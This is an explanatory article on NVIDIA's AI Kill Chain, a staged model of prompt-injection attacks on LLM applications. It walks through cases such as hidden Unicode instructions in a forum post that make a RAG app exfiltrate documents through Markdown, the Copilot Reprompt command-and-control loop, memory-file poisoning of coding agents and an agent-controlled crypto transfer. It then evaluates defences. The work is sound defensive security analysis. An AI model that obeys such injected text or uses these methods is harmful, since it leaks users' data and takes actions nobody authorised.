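# NVIDIA's AI Kill Chain: A Staged Model of Attacks on AI-Powered Applications

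## What the AI Kill Chain models and where it came from

The AI Kill Chain is a staged model of attacks on software built around a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. NVIDIA published it on its developer blog on 11 September 2025 as *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*. NVIDIA's site credits the post to Rich Harang, a principal security architect at the company who had earlier worked on machine learning for security at the US Army Research Laboratory, Sophos and Duo. The model has five stages: recon (studying the target), poison (placing malicious input where the LLM will process it), hijack (steering the LLM's output), persist (keeping that influence in stored data) and impact (causing an effect outside the LLM). It also has a loop called iterate/pivot, through which an attacker extends control over more autonomous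 systems. The post lists defences that could stop an attack at each stage and in the loop.

The AI Kill Chain models attacks on AI systems and excludes attacks that only use AI as a tool, such as phishing emails drafted by a chatbot. A central case is an attacker who hides instructions in a shared document so that a colleague's AI assistant leaks files. NVIDIA also places tainted training data and doctored images under the poison stage, but the post's worked example and most of its advice concern text that reaches an LLM while the application is running.

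### How an LLM application works

An LLM takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Harang (2024), in *Practical LLM Security*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, described how this produces a reply. Software picks a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the LLM again on the longer text, repeating until a stopping rule ends the process. The LLM keeps no record of the conversation between calls, so the application has to resend the earlier exchanges each time. The LLM's context is all the text it receives for one response: the developer's instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far, and whatever else the application adds.

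Much of an LLM application's usefulness, and most of its problems, come from what it adds to the LLM. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application looks up documents related to the user's question and adds them to the context before the LLM answers. This lets a company chatbot answer from internal files that were never in the LLM's training data. An application can also give the LLM tools. The developer describes some functions in the context (search the web, send an email, run code), and when the LLM's output names one of them with its parameters, the application runs the function and returns the result to the LLM. An agent is an application in which the LLM helps decide which steps to take and which tools to call. Even in an agent, the LLM produces only text, and other software acts on it.

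The security problem is that the LLM receives all of this material in one stream. In the 2024 talk, Harang gave the example of a request to translate a passage into German, where the passage contained an instruction to forget about translating and give the square root of 144. His slide showed three outputs: "12", a faithful German translation, and a translation followed by the answer. A person would probably recognize the passage as material to translate. The LLM processes the request and the passage as the same kind of input, and nothing in the mechanism guarantees which output it will produce.

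Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. The well-known fix is a parameterised query, which keeps the user's input in a slot that the database never interprets as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no such fix may ever exist for LLMs. Parameterised queries enforce a distinction that databases already make between commands and data, but LLMs have no built-in distinction to enforce. Developers can train an LLM to prioritise some instructions, or they can mark passages as data, but he sees both as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. His argument is based on how LLMs work but is not a proof, and he says cautiously that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated".

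### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits this gap when an attacker's text reaches the context and the LLM's output follows it. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types the malicious instructions. A well-known example is the "Do Anything Now" prompts that people once shared to get chatbots past their content filters. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in data that the application reads on another user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a document in a RAG database. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve the candidate, which requires no access to that software.

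In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. Until then, they wrote, people had assumed that an LLM's attacker was also the person typing to it. They tested the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, and found that instructions on the page took effect even when a human reader could not see them. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They also described injections that copy themselves into an assistant's memory and persist into later sessions, injections that fetch new instructions from the attacker's server, and worms that spread through email assistants that can both read and send messages.

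Greshake and colleagues had thus already described much of what NVIDIA later filed under persist and iterate/pivot in 2023. They sorted it by kind of harm (fraud, intrusion, malware and so on), which shows well how much could go wrong but gives a defender little sense of what happens first. Kai Greshake later joined NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group of offensive security professionals and data scientists who, according to NVIDIA, assess the company's own machine-learning systems. The older idea of putting the steps of an attack in order came from a defence contractor.

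### Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain

"Kill chain" is a military term. US targeting doctrine breaks an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. It speaks of a chain because a failure at any one step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, turned the idea around. All three worked at Lockheed Martin, and in their version the intruder runs the chain and the defender tries to interrupt it. They called it the intrusion kill chain; Lockheed Martin now uses the registered name Cyber Kill Chain. It has seven stages:

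1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponization: the intruder combines an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) with a remote-access program, typically inside an ordinary-looking PDF or Office file.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target by email, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs.
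5. Installation: the code installs a backdoor, which gives the intruder a lasting presence.
6. Command and control (C2): the infected machine contacts a server from which the intruder sends further instructions.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what the operation was for, usually exfiltration, the removal of confidential data.

The paper's central claim is that "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". It criticised the habit of responding only after a break-in, which lets the intruder complete the first four stages unopposed. The claim also depends on cost, because intruders who make repeated attempts have to reuse tools and infrastructure, and each reused part gives the defender something to recognise.

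In March 2009, Lockheed Martin's incident team caught a malicious PDF in an email about an aerospace conference, and a second, similar email the next day. Almost three weeks later came a third, with a different sender, a different subject ("Celebrities Without Makeup") and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw neither Microsoft nor defenders knew about. A defence that looked only for known exploits would have missed it. But the intruder had reused the internet address from the second attempt and the same backdoor, which let the team block the email. Because one block stops only one attempt, Hutchins and colleagues wanted defences at every stage, so that a persistent intruder could not succeed by changing just one part of the attack.

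NVIDIA kept the sequence of stages and the aim of breaking it, but had to change the middle stages. An attack on an LLM application may involve no exploit code or backdoor program, because a paragraph of English placed where the model will process it can serve as both.

### From two conditions to five stages

The main advice in Harang's 2024 talk was to treat everything an LLM outputs as if an attacker could control it, and to treat anyone who can get content into the prompt as a potential attacker. The talk did not include a chain. By February 2025, in NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, this advice had become two conditions for exploiting an AI application: the adversary must be able to get data into the system, and that data must be able to trigger some effect downstream.

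Lynch and Harang (2025), in *From Prompts to Pwns*, put the conditions in sequence. This was another Black Hat talk, on 6 August 2025, and Becca Lynch is an offensive security researcher on the AI Red Team. Their sequence has three links:

1. Untrusted input enters a system.
2. Something open to adversarial manipulation, such as an LLM, parses or alters the input.
3. The result goes to a tool or plugin, which acts on it.

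They called this the "Universal Antipattern" (an antipattern is a recurring design mistake). Later in the talk, they showed the same three links under the heading "An 'AI Kill Chain'". Witts (2025), in *NVIDIA Demonstrates AI Agent Exploits*, reported from the conference that the speakers had modelled their defensive framework on the traditional cyber kill chain.

One demonstration targeted Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email. An attacker sends the victim an email with instructions for answering payroll questions (first link). When the victim later asks where to find payroll information, the application retrieves that email, and the LLM follows its instructions and asks the victim to log in again (second link). A URL in the reply then sends the credentials to the attacker's site (third link). According to Witts, Microsoft responded by redacting external web addresses,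 and researchers at Aim Labs later found ways around the fix.

Another demonstration shows that direct injection can harm more than the attacker's own session, contrary to the usual view. PandasAI, an open-source tool, answers questions about a dataset by having an LLM write Python code and then running it. Lynch and Harang used a carefully layered question to run code of their choosing on the host computer. The attacker here was the user, but the computer could easily belong to somebody else. In such a case, the damage depends far more on the third link, the tool, than on who typed the prompt.

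The talk drew three first principles from this. The first, "assume prompt injection", adapts the older security rule "assume breach". Designers assume that an attacker will at some point control the LLM's output, and they build the rest of the system to withstand that. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) quotes Harang as saying that the LLM "will hallucinate and do dumb things" anyway, so the assumption is useful even when nobody is attacking. The second principle, "If the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it", means that any confidential document in the context could leak. The third, "Once tainted, always untrusted", means that once attacker-controlled text enters a run, nothing the LLM produces from it should be trusted.

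Five weeks later, the AI Kill Chain post opened with the first of these as its guiding principle. The three links became its poison, hijack and impact stages. The post added recon, persist and the loop, each of which has a precedent in Lockheed Martin's model or in the 2023 work on indirect injection. The principle has held up so far. In July 2026, after six months of testing agents, the red team reported in NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* that the most advanced LLMs were harder to manipulate, but that an attacker with enough time and expertise could still subvert nearly all of them.

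### Autonomy levels

How far an attack can go after a hijack depends partly on how much of the application's path the LLM controls. NVIDIA measures that control with a scale from the February 2025 post.

| Level | What determines the next step | Example from NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing to determine: one request, one call to one model | A hosted service that runs a single model |
| 1 | Fixed code: several calls, always in the same order | A virtual screening workflow for drug discovery |
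| 2 | An AI model, but only at decision points the developer fixed in advance | A RAG pipeline for company documents |
| 3 | An AI model, which can call tools freely, revise its plan and choose when to stop | An agent that operates a computer |

The scale measures how hard it is to work out where untrusted data might go. Level 1 has a single path, which a developer can trace on paper. Level 2 has branches but no loops, so the number of possible paths is finite and a developer can check each one. Level 3 allows loops, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that picks one of five tools at each of ten steps has nearly ten million possible sequences.

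NVIDIA stresses that a higher autonomy level makes a system less predictable but not necessarily riskier. The risk comes mostly from the tools. A level 3 agent with no sensitive tools can do little worse than misinform its user, provided that something checks its output before use, and a level 1 workflow can safely include a sensitive tool if no untrusted data ever reaches it. This distinction is useful, but autonomy and risk are hard to separate in practice. People build level 3 agents so that they can use many tools, and the higher the level, the harder it is to keep an attacker's text out. Witts's account of the Black Hat talk says that level 3 agents pose the highest risk.

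The levels also determine which parts of the AI Kill Chain apply. In the post's example, an attack on a simple RAG application, the iterate/pivot loop does not apply because the application is "only a 'Level 1' agent" with a fixed sequence of steps. The February table had put a RAG pipeline at level 2. These classifications are consistent if the first application always runs the same search and the second uses an AI model to decide whether and how to search. Knowing that an application uses RAG is therefore not enough to determine its level without checking which decisions its code leaves to the model.

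## The five stages and the loop, defined and tested on examples

NVIDIA defines each stage by what the attacker does in it. A stricter test is what the attacker gains during the stage. NVIDIA's worked example is detailed enough to apply that test. In it, a company runs a RAG application that answers questions from a vector database, which finds documents by similarity of meaning. The database holds valuable internal documents behind access control, and the attacker is not authorized to read them.

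### Recon

In recon, the attacker gains only knowledge of the application, which they use to plan the rest of the attack. They want to know how data they control can reach a model, which tools and open-source libraries the application uses, where it has guardrails (filters on what enters or leaves a model), and what information it retains.

In the example, the attacker finds that the application runs three models: one that converts text into numbers for the search, one that reorders the search results, and an LLM that writes the answer. The documentation suggests that the database is worth attacking. Testing shows that the application also collects comments from a developer forum, where the attacker can post. The web page that displays the answers accepts injected styling, which the attacker might use to extract data. The application also does not remove certain Unicode characters that an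 LLM reads as text but that are invisible on the screen. Security researchers call hiding text in these characters ASCII smuggling.

The attacker could learn some of this by reading, but only an experiment could show that the hidden characters affect the LLM. In NVIDIA's model, the attacker tries several kinds of injection during recon and watches for effects. Recon therefore includes small injections and, when they work, small hijacks. It is better defined by its purpose than by its place in the sequence, because an attacker can return to it at any time.

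### Poison

In the poison stage, the attacker places malicious input where a model will process it. The two main variants are direct and indirect prompt injection. NVIDIA also lists tainted training data, adversarial examples (tiny changes to an image or sound file that make a model misclassify it) and visual payloads, such as stickers that mislead a self-driving car.

The attacker in the example writes a forum post with instructions hidden in invisible characters. A program that gathers new material for the application copies the post into the vector database. The application retrieves text from this database when it answers other people, but the LLM has not processed the post yet.

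Malicious text planted in a database may never be retrieved. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted such text in 11 standard collections that researchers use to test search systems. Without tuning, it never came up in response to ordinary questions, because legitimate documents were a better match. Many earlier experiments had avoided this problem, for instance by having the user ask about the latest email and making the malicious email the latest. When Chang and colleagues added a short prefix tuned to a question they expected a user to ask, retrieval rose to nearly 100%. A capable attacker who can guess the question can therefore get past this obstacle, but poisoning the database without such tuning may achieve nothing.

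### Hijack

Hijack begins when the LLM processes the malicious input and its output starts to serve the attacker. NVIDIA lists four patterns: tool calls with parameters the attacker chose, confidential data encoded into the output, deliberate misinformation, and payloads that take effect only for particular users or in particular situations. In an agent, the attacker may also change the LLM's goal, which affects every later step.

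In the example, a different user asks a question about the topic of the forum post. The application retrieves the post along with internal documents and sends everything to the LLM in one prompt. The LLM follows the hidden instructions and encodes the related documents into Markdown, the notation that chat applications convert into links, images and formatting.

The attacker still can't open the database, but they are now using somebody else's access, because the application fetched the documents for a person who was entitled to ask. NVIDIA says this is the point where the attacker gains "functional control". But the documents are still inside the company's systems, in an answer that nobody has opened.

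### Persist

Persistence turns a single hijack into continuing influence. The attacker gets malicious content into something that the application keeps, so that it can take effect again without a new delivery. NVIDIA names four places where this can happen:

- Session history: the application resends the conversation with every call, so injected text stays active until the session ends.
- Cross-session memory: the application saves notes about a user, and a malicious note comes back in later conversations.
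- Shared resources: a poisoned entry in a RAG database or knowledge base can affect everyone whose question retrieves it.
- Agent plans: the attacker's aim becomes part of an agent's goals, and the agent keeps pursuing it.

NVIDIA calls persistence "automatic" in the RAG example, since further questions can trigger the forum post as long as it stays in the database. But the post was in the database before anyone asked the first question, so the attacker gained persistence during the poison stage, before the hijack, and nothing further happens in the persist stage.

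NVIDIA's order suits cross-session memory much better. The LLM usually helps decide what to save, so the attacker needs one hijack to create the malicious note and another to exploit it. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured these steps separately in 486 test cases with five LLMs. The agent saved the malicious content in 77% of attempts. Saved content returned to the context of a later session 86% of the time, and when it did, it changed the agent's behaviour as the attacker intended 65% of the time. Overall, 42% of attempts succeeded. Most failures to save were explicit refusals, which suggests that an attacker often has to get the LLM to comply before anything persists.

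Content stored in files that the agent always loads returned every time, while content that the agent had to look up returned only about half the time. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) calls these retrieval-independent and retrieval-dependent persistence. The forum post in NVIDIA's example has the weaker, retrieval-dependent kind.

An attacker can also gain persistence without a hijack. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) put malicious rules directly into the files that coding agents consult for instructions. One rule required code that would expose the user's private key. In ten trials of several sessions each, Claude Opus 4.7 never followed the rule but always left it in the file. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had followed the same rule in eight of ten single-session trials, so a user who switched to a cheaper model could set off an attack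 that had so far failed. In another case, GPT-5.2 didn't carry out a harmful installation instruction, but it strengthened the attacker's foothold by moving the instruction from a reference file into the file that the agent loads automatically.

Once a malicious rule is in an agent's memory, the agent is more likely than not to follow it. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removed the original malicious content, started a new session with an ordinary task, and checked whether the agent still followed the saved rule. In the indirect injection cases, the agent followed it 59–76% of the time, depending on the agent and LLM. These figures are probably high for current systems, because the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention and the main tests used two older LLMs, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the influence lasted across sessions. In a separate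 test with Claude Code, four unrelated sessions between the injection and the final task lowered the attack's overall success rate by only five percentage points. The influence was also hard to notice. In more than half of the indirect cases with a saved rule, the agent made the attacker's choice while completing the user's task with no apparent irregularity.

### Iterate/pivot

In the iterate/pivot loop, NVIDIA describes three ways an attacker can use a hijacked agent to extend control. The attacker can pivot by poisoning more data sources to reach other users or workflows. They can iterate on the agent's plans, replacing its goals with their own. They can also establish command and control (C2) by having the agent fetch new instructions on every pass, which lets them change the attack while it is running.

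The RAG example doesn't use the loop, because the application is at level 1 on NVIDIA's autonomy scale and always runs the same steps. The hidden instructions in the forum post can change what the LLM writes, but they can't make the application run another search or open another file. The answer goes straight to the user. If the LLM could judge the first results inadequate and request a second search, the same application would be at level 2, or at level 3 if it could search without limit.

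A fixed sequence rules out rewritten plans and C2, since the LLM makes no plan and can't ask for new instructions, but it doesn't necessarily rule out a pivot. If the company saved the application's answers in the same database, a hijacked answer could carry the hidden instructions back into it, where the next question could retrieve them. Morris II, an experimental worm from 2024 that Brodt and colleagues discuss, spread in roughly this way through email assistants that used RAG. A malicious email caused the assistant to copy the instructions into its outgoing mail, which other people's assistants then read. This kind of spread depends much more on where the output goes than on how many decisions the LLM makes.

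#### Reprompt: a session that kept fetching instructions

Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Personal assistant, is a clear case of C2. According to *Reprompt*, a report by Varonis, the data-security company that discovered the attack, the victim only had to click a link to the genuine Copilot site. The link contained a prompt, which Copilot ran as though the victim had typed it. The prompt led Copilot to contact a server the attacker controlled. Each reply from the server contained another instruction, which led to another request. Each new instruction could build on the previous answers, so the attacker didn't have to decide in advance what to steal. Varonis' examples included the victim's location and a summary of their last conversation. The exchange continued even after the victim closed the chat.

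Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*, reported the attack on 14 January 2026, after Microsoft had patched it. The business product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, was not vulnerable to Reprompt, but in June Varonis announced a similar attack chain against Copilot Enterprise Search.

The RAG attack and Reprompt both end with a request to the attacker's server. In the RAG example, the user's browser makes the request, and the server's reply never reaches the LLM. In Reprompt, the server's reply went back to the LLM as its next instruction, which made the loop possible. This also made the attack hard to investigate, because the original link contained only the first instruction and didn't show which data the later ones had requested.

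Reprompt's malicious instructions only had to persist for one session, and Brodt and colleagues classify the attack as session persistence combined with C2. They argue that C2 always requires some persistence, since an attacker cannot keep directing a system that retains nothing of the attack. NVIDIA doesn't state this dependency, but its model is consistent with it, since the persist stage comes before the loop.

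The case fits the AI Kill Chain less well if impact is read as happening only once, at the end. Each request to the server could carry data out and bring the next instruction back. The attacker received stolen data on the first pass through the loop and more on each later pass.

### Impact

At the impact stage, the hijacked output affects systems, data or people outside the model, and the attacker achieves some or all of their goal. NVIDIA lists changes to files, databases or settings; financial transactions; data exfiltration; and messages that impersonate a trusted user.

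In the RAG example, the user asks a question and opens the reply. The browser then renders the reply's Markdown and sends a request containing the encoded documents to the attacker's server, without any further action by the user.

NVIDIA observes that a model often cannot cause impact by itself, and that its outputs do so when other software acts on them. This works well for tools and browsers, but misinformation is harder to fit. NVIDIA lists it as a form of hijack, yet none of the listed impacts covers a person who makes a bad decision because of a false answer. The definition of impact does include effects on users, so the most sensible reading is that the hijack produces the false answer and the impact occurs when somebody relies on it. On that reading, the last step is a person's decision, which software cannot control.

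### Which boundaries mark a real change

#### Exfiltration under two stages

NVIDIA lists data exfiltration under both hijack and impact and describes it almost identically each time, as sensitive data encoded into outputs, for example in URLs. The RAG example shows how to separate the two. The hijack is complete when the LLM has written the documents into its answer, and the impact happens when the browser sends them out. Between those moments, the attacker controls the text but doesn't yet have the documents. Tool calls work the same way, because other software still has to run them. The two stages are distinct, although NVIDIA's label for the hijack variant is misleading because no data has left yet.

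NVIDIA's lists don't always separate the hijack stage from the impact stage. They include "file writes" among the ways to encode data during a hijack, although writing a file also changes state and is therefore an impact. In an application that runs tool calls immediately, the two stages may be a fraction of a second apart, but they are still different events in different software.

#### Direct injection

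When the attacker is the user, poison and hijack happen in a single exchange, in which the attacker types the text and the LLM responds. NVIDIA says the effects are usually confined to the attacker's own session. If such an attack produces some forbidden text and goes no further, the attacker has arguably gained little beyond material for recon.

The exceptions are applications that control money, data or computing power that the user isn't supposed to command. A direct injection against one of these can have a real impact. Lynch and Harang's attack on PandasAI ran code on a host computer, which could belong to someone else. Brodt and colleagues recount that in November 2024 a user got the Freysa agent to transfer about $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet it controlled. That attack didn't require hijacking a second user or establishing persistence.

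Reprompt combines features of NVIDIA's two main variants, direct and indirect injection. The malicious prompt entered through the user's input, as in direct injection, but an attacker wrote it, as in indirect injection. Classifying it by who wrote the prompt makes it indirect, which seems more useful because the user's data was at risk.

#### Poison that is not a prompt

Training-data poisoning, adversarial examples and stickers share the poison stage with prompt injection because all of them introduce malicious input, but they have less in common after that. Tainted training data changes the model's parameters, so there may be no malicious text in the context when the application runs, and deleting a document from a database won't undo the change. The poison and persist stages coincide even more completely here than in the RAG example. A sticker on a road sign leaves the model unchanged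 and contains no instructions. It causes a vision model to misread what the camera sees, and it stops working when somebody takes it down.

Images that contain written instructions belong with prompt injection. In one test, Wang and colleagues put a request to remember a biased ranking rule into an image on a web page. Claude Code, running the recent Claude Haiku 5.5, later made the attacker's choice in 40% of cases, compared with 42.5% when the same request was plain text and 2.5% when the image was clean. The image worked almost as well as the text because the LLM treated both as language. NVIDIA's category of "visual payloads" includes both this attack and the misleading sticker, although they work by different mechanisms.

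#### Stages and properties

The poison and persist stages overlap because persistence is often a property of where the attacker put the text rather than a separate step. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) avoids this problem by using one field for how the malicious text arrived and another for whether it persists. The forum post would be recorded as indirect delivery with persistence in a document collection, and a backdoor from tainted training data would have its own entry in the persistence field. This describes the attack more exactly but loses some of the information about order that a chain gives a defender.

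A boundary between stages marks a real change in the attacker's position if an attack can reach it and fail to cross it. The boundary between poison and hijack meets this test, because the text Chang and colleagues planted went unread, and Opus 4.7 left a malicious rule in its files without following it. The boundary between hijack and impact also meets it, because a browser can refuse to send what the LLM has encoded. Persist is a separate stage when a hijacked LLM has to save something new, as with cross-session memory, but only a convention when the original delivery already put the text into lasting storage. The loop is a real change when the attacker can send new instructions or reach another system. The boundary around recon is mostly a convention, since the attacker keeps learning from every attempt, including failed ones.

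## The defences proposed for each stage and how well they hold

NVIDIA lists four or five "defensive priorities" for each stage and for the loop, but reports no tests of them. The table gives the main priorities.

| Stage | Main defences |
|---|---|
| Recon | Limit access to authorised users; strip technical details from error messages and outputs; watch for probing; fine-tune the model to resist attacks |
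| Poison | Filter all incoming data, including internal sources; rephrase it before use; watch for unusual additions to databases |
| Hijack | Keep untrusted and sensitive data out of the same context; train the model to resist injection; check tool calls against the user's request; inspect outputs |
| Persist | Filter data before saving it; let users see and delete memories; record where data came from; require approval for writes to shared data |
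| Iterate/pivot | Restrict tools; keep checking the agent's plan against the user's intent; keep untrusted data separate on every pass; require approval when an agent widens its scope |
| Impact | Identify sensitive actions and put approval or policy checks in front of them; give each tool a narrow function; remove scripts and untrusted links; restrict what the browser may load |

### Where each control would cut the RAG attack

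In the RAG example, hidden instructions in a forum post make the LLM encode internal documents into an answer, and the user's browser sends them to the attacker. The earliest place to stop this is the program that copies the post into the database. It could strip out the invisible Unicode characters that hide the instructions, a fixed rule that should work every time against that trick. The attacker could still write the instructions in visible text, so NVIDIA also suggests running an injection detector over the post, but says only that this would help "complicate" the attack.

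Separating the data would keep the attack from getting past the hijack stage. The application would send the forum post to the LLM in one call and the internal documents in another. The hidden instructions might still hijack the first call, but it would contain nothing confidential. The data must stay separate until the user gets the answer, though. If a third call merged the two results, a hijacked summary of the post could carry the instructions into a context with internal data. Ordinary code that displays the two results side by side would avoid this.

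Recording which sources went into each answer would let the company identify afterwards which answers had drawn on the post, which documents might have leaked, and which database entry to delete, but it wouldn't prevent the first theft.

The remaining controls act on the answer. If the application filters every URL out of the LLM's output, the browser has nothing to request. But the filter has to recognise every form a URL can take, and researchers got around Microsoft Copilot's redaction of web addresses, which suggests that this is difficult. Another control is a content security policy (CSP), a set of rules that a website sends to the browser about where a page may load images, styles and other content from. A strict CSP stops the browser from requesting such content from the attacker's server, even if the LLM has followed the attacker's instructions and the filter has missed the link.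 A CSP generally doesn't stop a user from clicking a link, so the filter is still useful.

Detectors, rephrasing and model training make malicious text less likely to take control of the LLM. Separation, narrow tool permissions, human approval and blocked network requests limit what a hijacked LLM can do. NVIDIA's principle "assume prompt injection" implies that these limits matter more, and the test results support this.

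### Detectors and trained resistance against adaptive attackers

Developers have usually tested these defences on a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can see an attempt fail and change it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt in this way, using several kinds of automated optimisation and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. An automated search got past three of the four detectors tested in over 90% of cases, and past the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%.

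These are close to worst-case figures, because the search had plenty of computing power and received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which an outsider wouldn't normally see. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more limited attacker, which had six rounds of revision and was told only whether each attempt had succeeded. PIGuard had blocked every standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the revised attacks succeeded 28% of the time.

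The wording of the user's request greatly affected how often the attacks succeeded. With PIGuard in place, they succeeded in 17% of cases when the user had specified the whole task, and in 54% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as everything on a to-do list. In the second case, the injected text can look like one more item on the list, so it doesn't have to look like an instruction to override anything.

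PIGuard also reduced the share of tasks that the GPT-4o-mini agent completed when no attack was under way, from 67% to 44%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) illustrates why with a harmless tool message, "Password updated.", that PIGuard classified as an attack. Liu compared fifteen detectors at settings where only 1% of harmless texts would trigger a false alarm. PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in one benchmark and 2% in another. A newer detector from Horizon-Labs, trained on the kind of text that agents read, caught 82% and 100% on two agent benchmarks, with almost no false alarms at its normal setting. A detector suited to the text it screens can therefore be useful, but Liu tested only fixed attacks, so these detection rates are upper bounds.

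*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, reports that some models can identify an injection when asked to look for one but follow the same injection while doing a task.

Models' trained resistance to attacks has improved a lot since 2025. With no added defence, Ma and colleagues' attacks succeeded 52% of the time against GPT-4o-mini but only 2% of the time against the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. By autumn 2026, attacks collected from human testers in a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

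Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) then built a stronger attacker, described in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. It used sixteen LLM agents that worked in teams, shared notes and copied each other's best attempts, with up to 320 tries per scenario. An attack succeeded if it made the target call a particular tool unrelated to the user's task. The attacker failed against the most robust target, Gemini 4 Argon, in 66 of 100 scenarios. It failed against Gemini 3.6 Flash and three leading open-weight models in one scenario each.

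The attacker's ability mattered as much as its persistence. Within 150 tries, three weaker Gemini models never beat Gemini 4 Argon, while agents running Gemini 4 Argon itself beat it in 13 scenarios. A model that looks secure today may therefore become less secure as attackers get better models.

Google's products are probably more secure than the 66% figure suggests, because the researchers switched off all defences outside the model. The tool calls were also mostly harmless in themselves, so a model's tendency to refuse harmful actions gave it little protection. Even so, Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should not rely only on hardening the model.

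### How attacks moved through NVIDIA's research assistant

Most of these tests treat the agent as a single target. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, looks inside one agent, the AI-Q Research Assistant. The assistant searches a user's documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary with further searches, and writes a report, always in that order.

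The researchers inserted malicious text either into the user's request or directly into the search results. Direct insertion did not test whether the application would retrieve the text, so the results show what happens after a successful poisoning. The researchers scored the output of three successive components from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the attack fully worked). They ran 21 attacks five times each in 22 scenarios, for a total of 2,310 runs. The accompanying dataset contains 2,596 security runs without defences and 2,600 with them.

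Malicious text from search results weakened as it moved through the system, with its average score falling from 0.38 after the first summary to 0.17 in the final report. The paper describes reductions of 68% and 65% at the two later steps, but the scores fit only if those are the shares that remained. The score for malicious requests from the user rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44. A plausible reason for the difference is that each rewriting step drops material that seems irrelevant to the user's request, which doesn't help when the request itself is malicious. The results give some support to NVIDIA's advice to rephrase incoming data.

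Despite this fading, at least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios. One of the three scenarios where none succeeded involved trying to make the instructions copy themselves from step to step. That result is encouraging for this application, but it is little evidence about agents that can write to shared data.

In a few scenarios, the attacker wanted the report to include a link or an irrelevant phrase. For these, the researchers added an instruction telling the final component to leave them out. The attacks' average score fell by about half, but at least one attack still fully succeeded in each scenario. The researchers didn't measure whether the instruction made the reports less useful.

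A separate experiment tested 2,200 user requests for harmful content, such as hateful or violent material. Prompt rules and a small filtering model together reduced the success rate from 24.0% to 3.7%. But the requests were not adapted to the defences, and a filter for hateful text might not detect an encoded document.

### What extra layers add

If every defence lets some attacks through, an obvious response is to use several. Suppose four defences each stop 70% of attempts and fail independently. An attempt gets past all four with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.81%, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (1 − 0.0081)¹⁰⁰). Kurakin and colleagues' attacker made up to 320 attempts and learned from them.

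It is also generous to assume that the defences fail independently. If all four miss the same kinds of attack, the same 30% of attempts may get past every one of them, and the last three layers add nothing. Detectors trained on similar collections of attacks could easily miss the same ones. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked when they combined several detectors.

A defence layer should add more protection if it works differently from the others. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine systems with different defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Planted secrets are presumably easy to filter for, but a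 confidential document that the LLM had paraphrased would be harder to catch.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is the strongest form of separation that NVIDIA names. NVIDIA's post lists it among techniques to "train models to resist injection patterns", but CaMeL doesn't train the model. It changes the system around it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

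1. A "privileged" LLM reads the request, but never the email, and writes a short program: fetch the email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A "quarantined" LLM, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the privileged LLM.
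4. The interpreter keeps track of where the address came from. These labels, called capabilities, also record who may read a piece of data.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is trusted, it sends the reminder. If not, it can ask the user or refuse.

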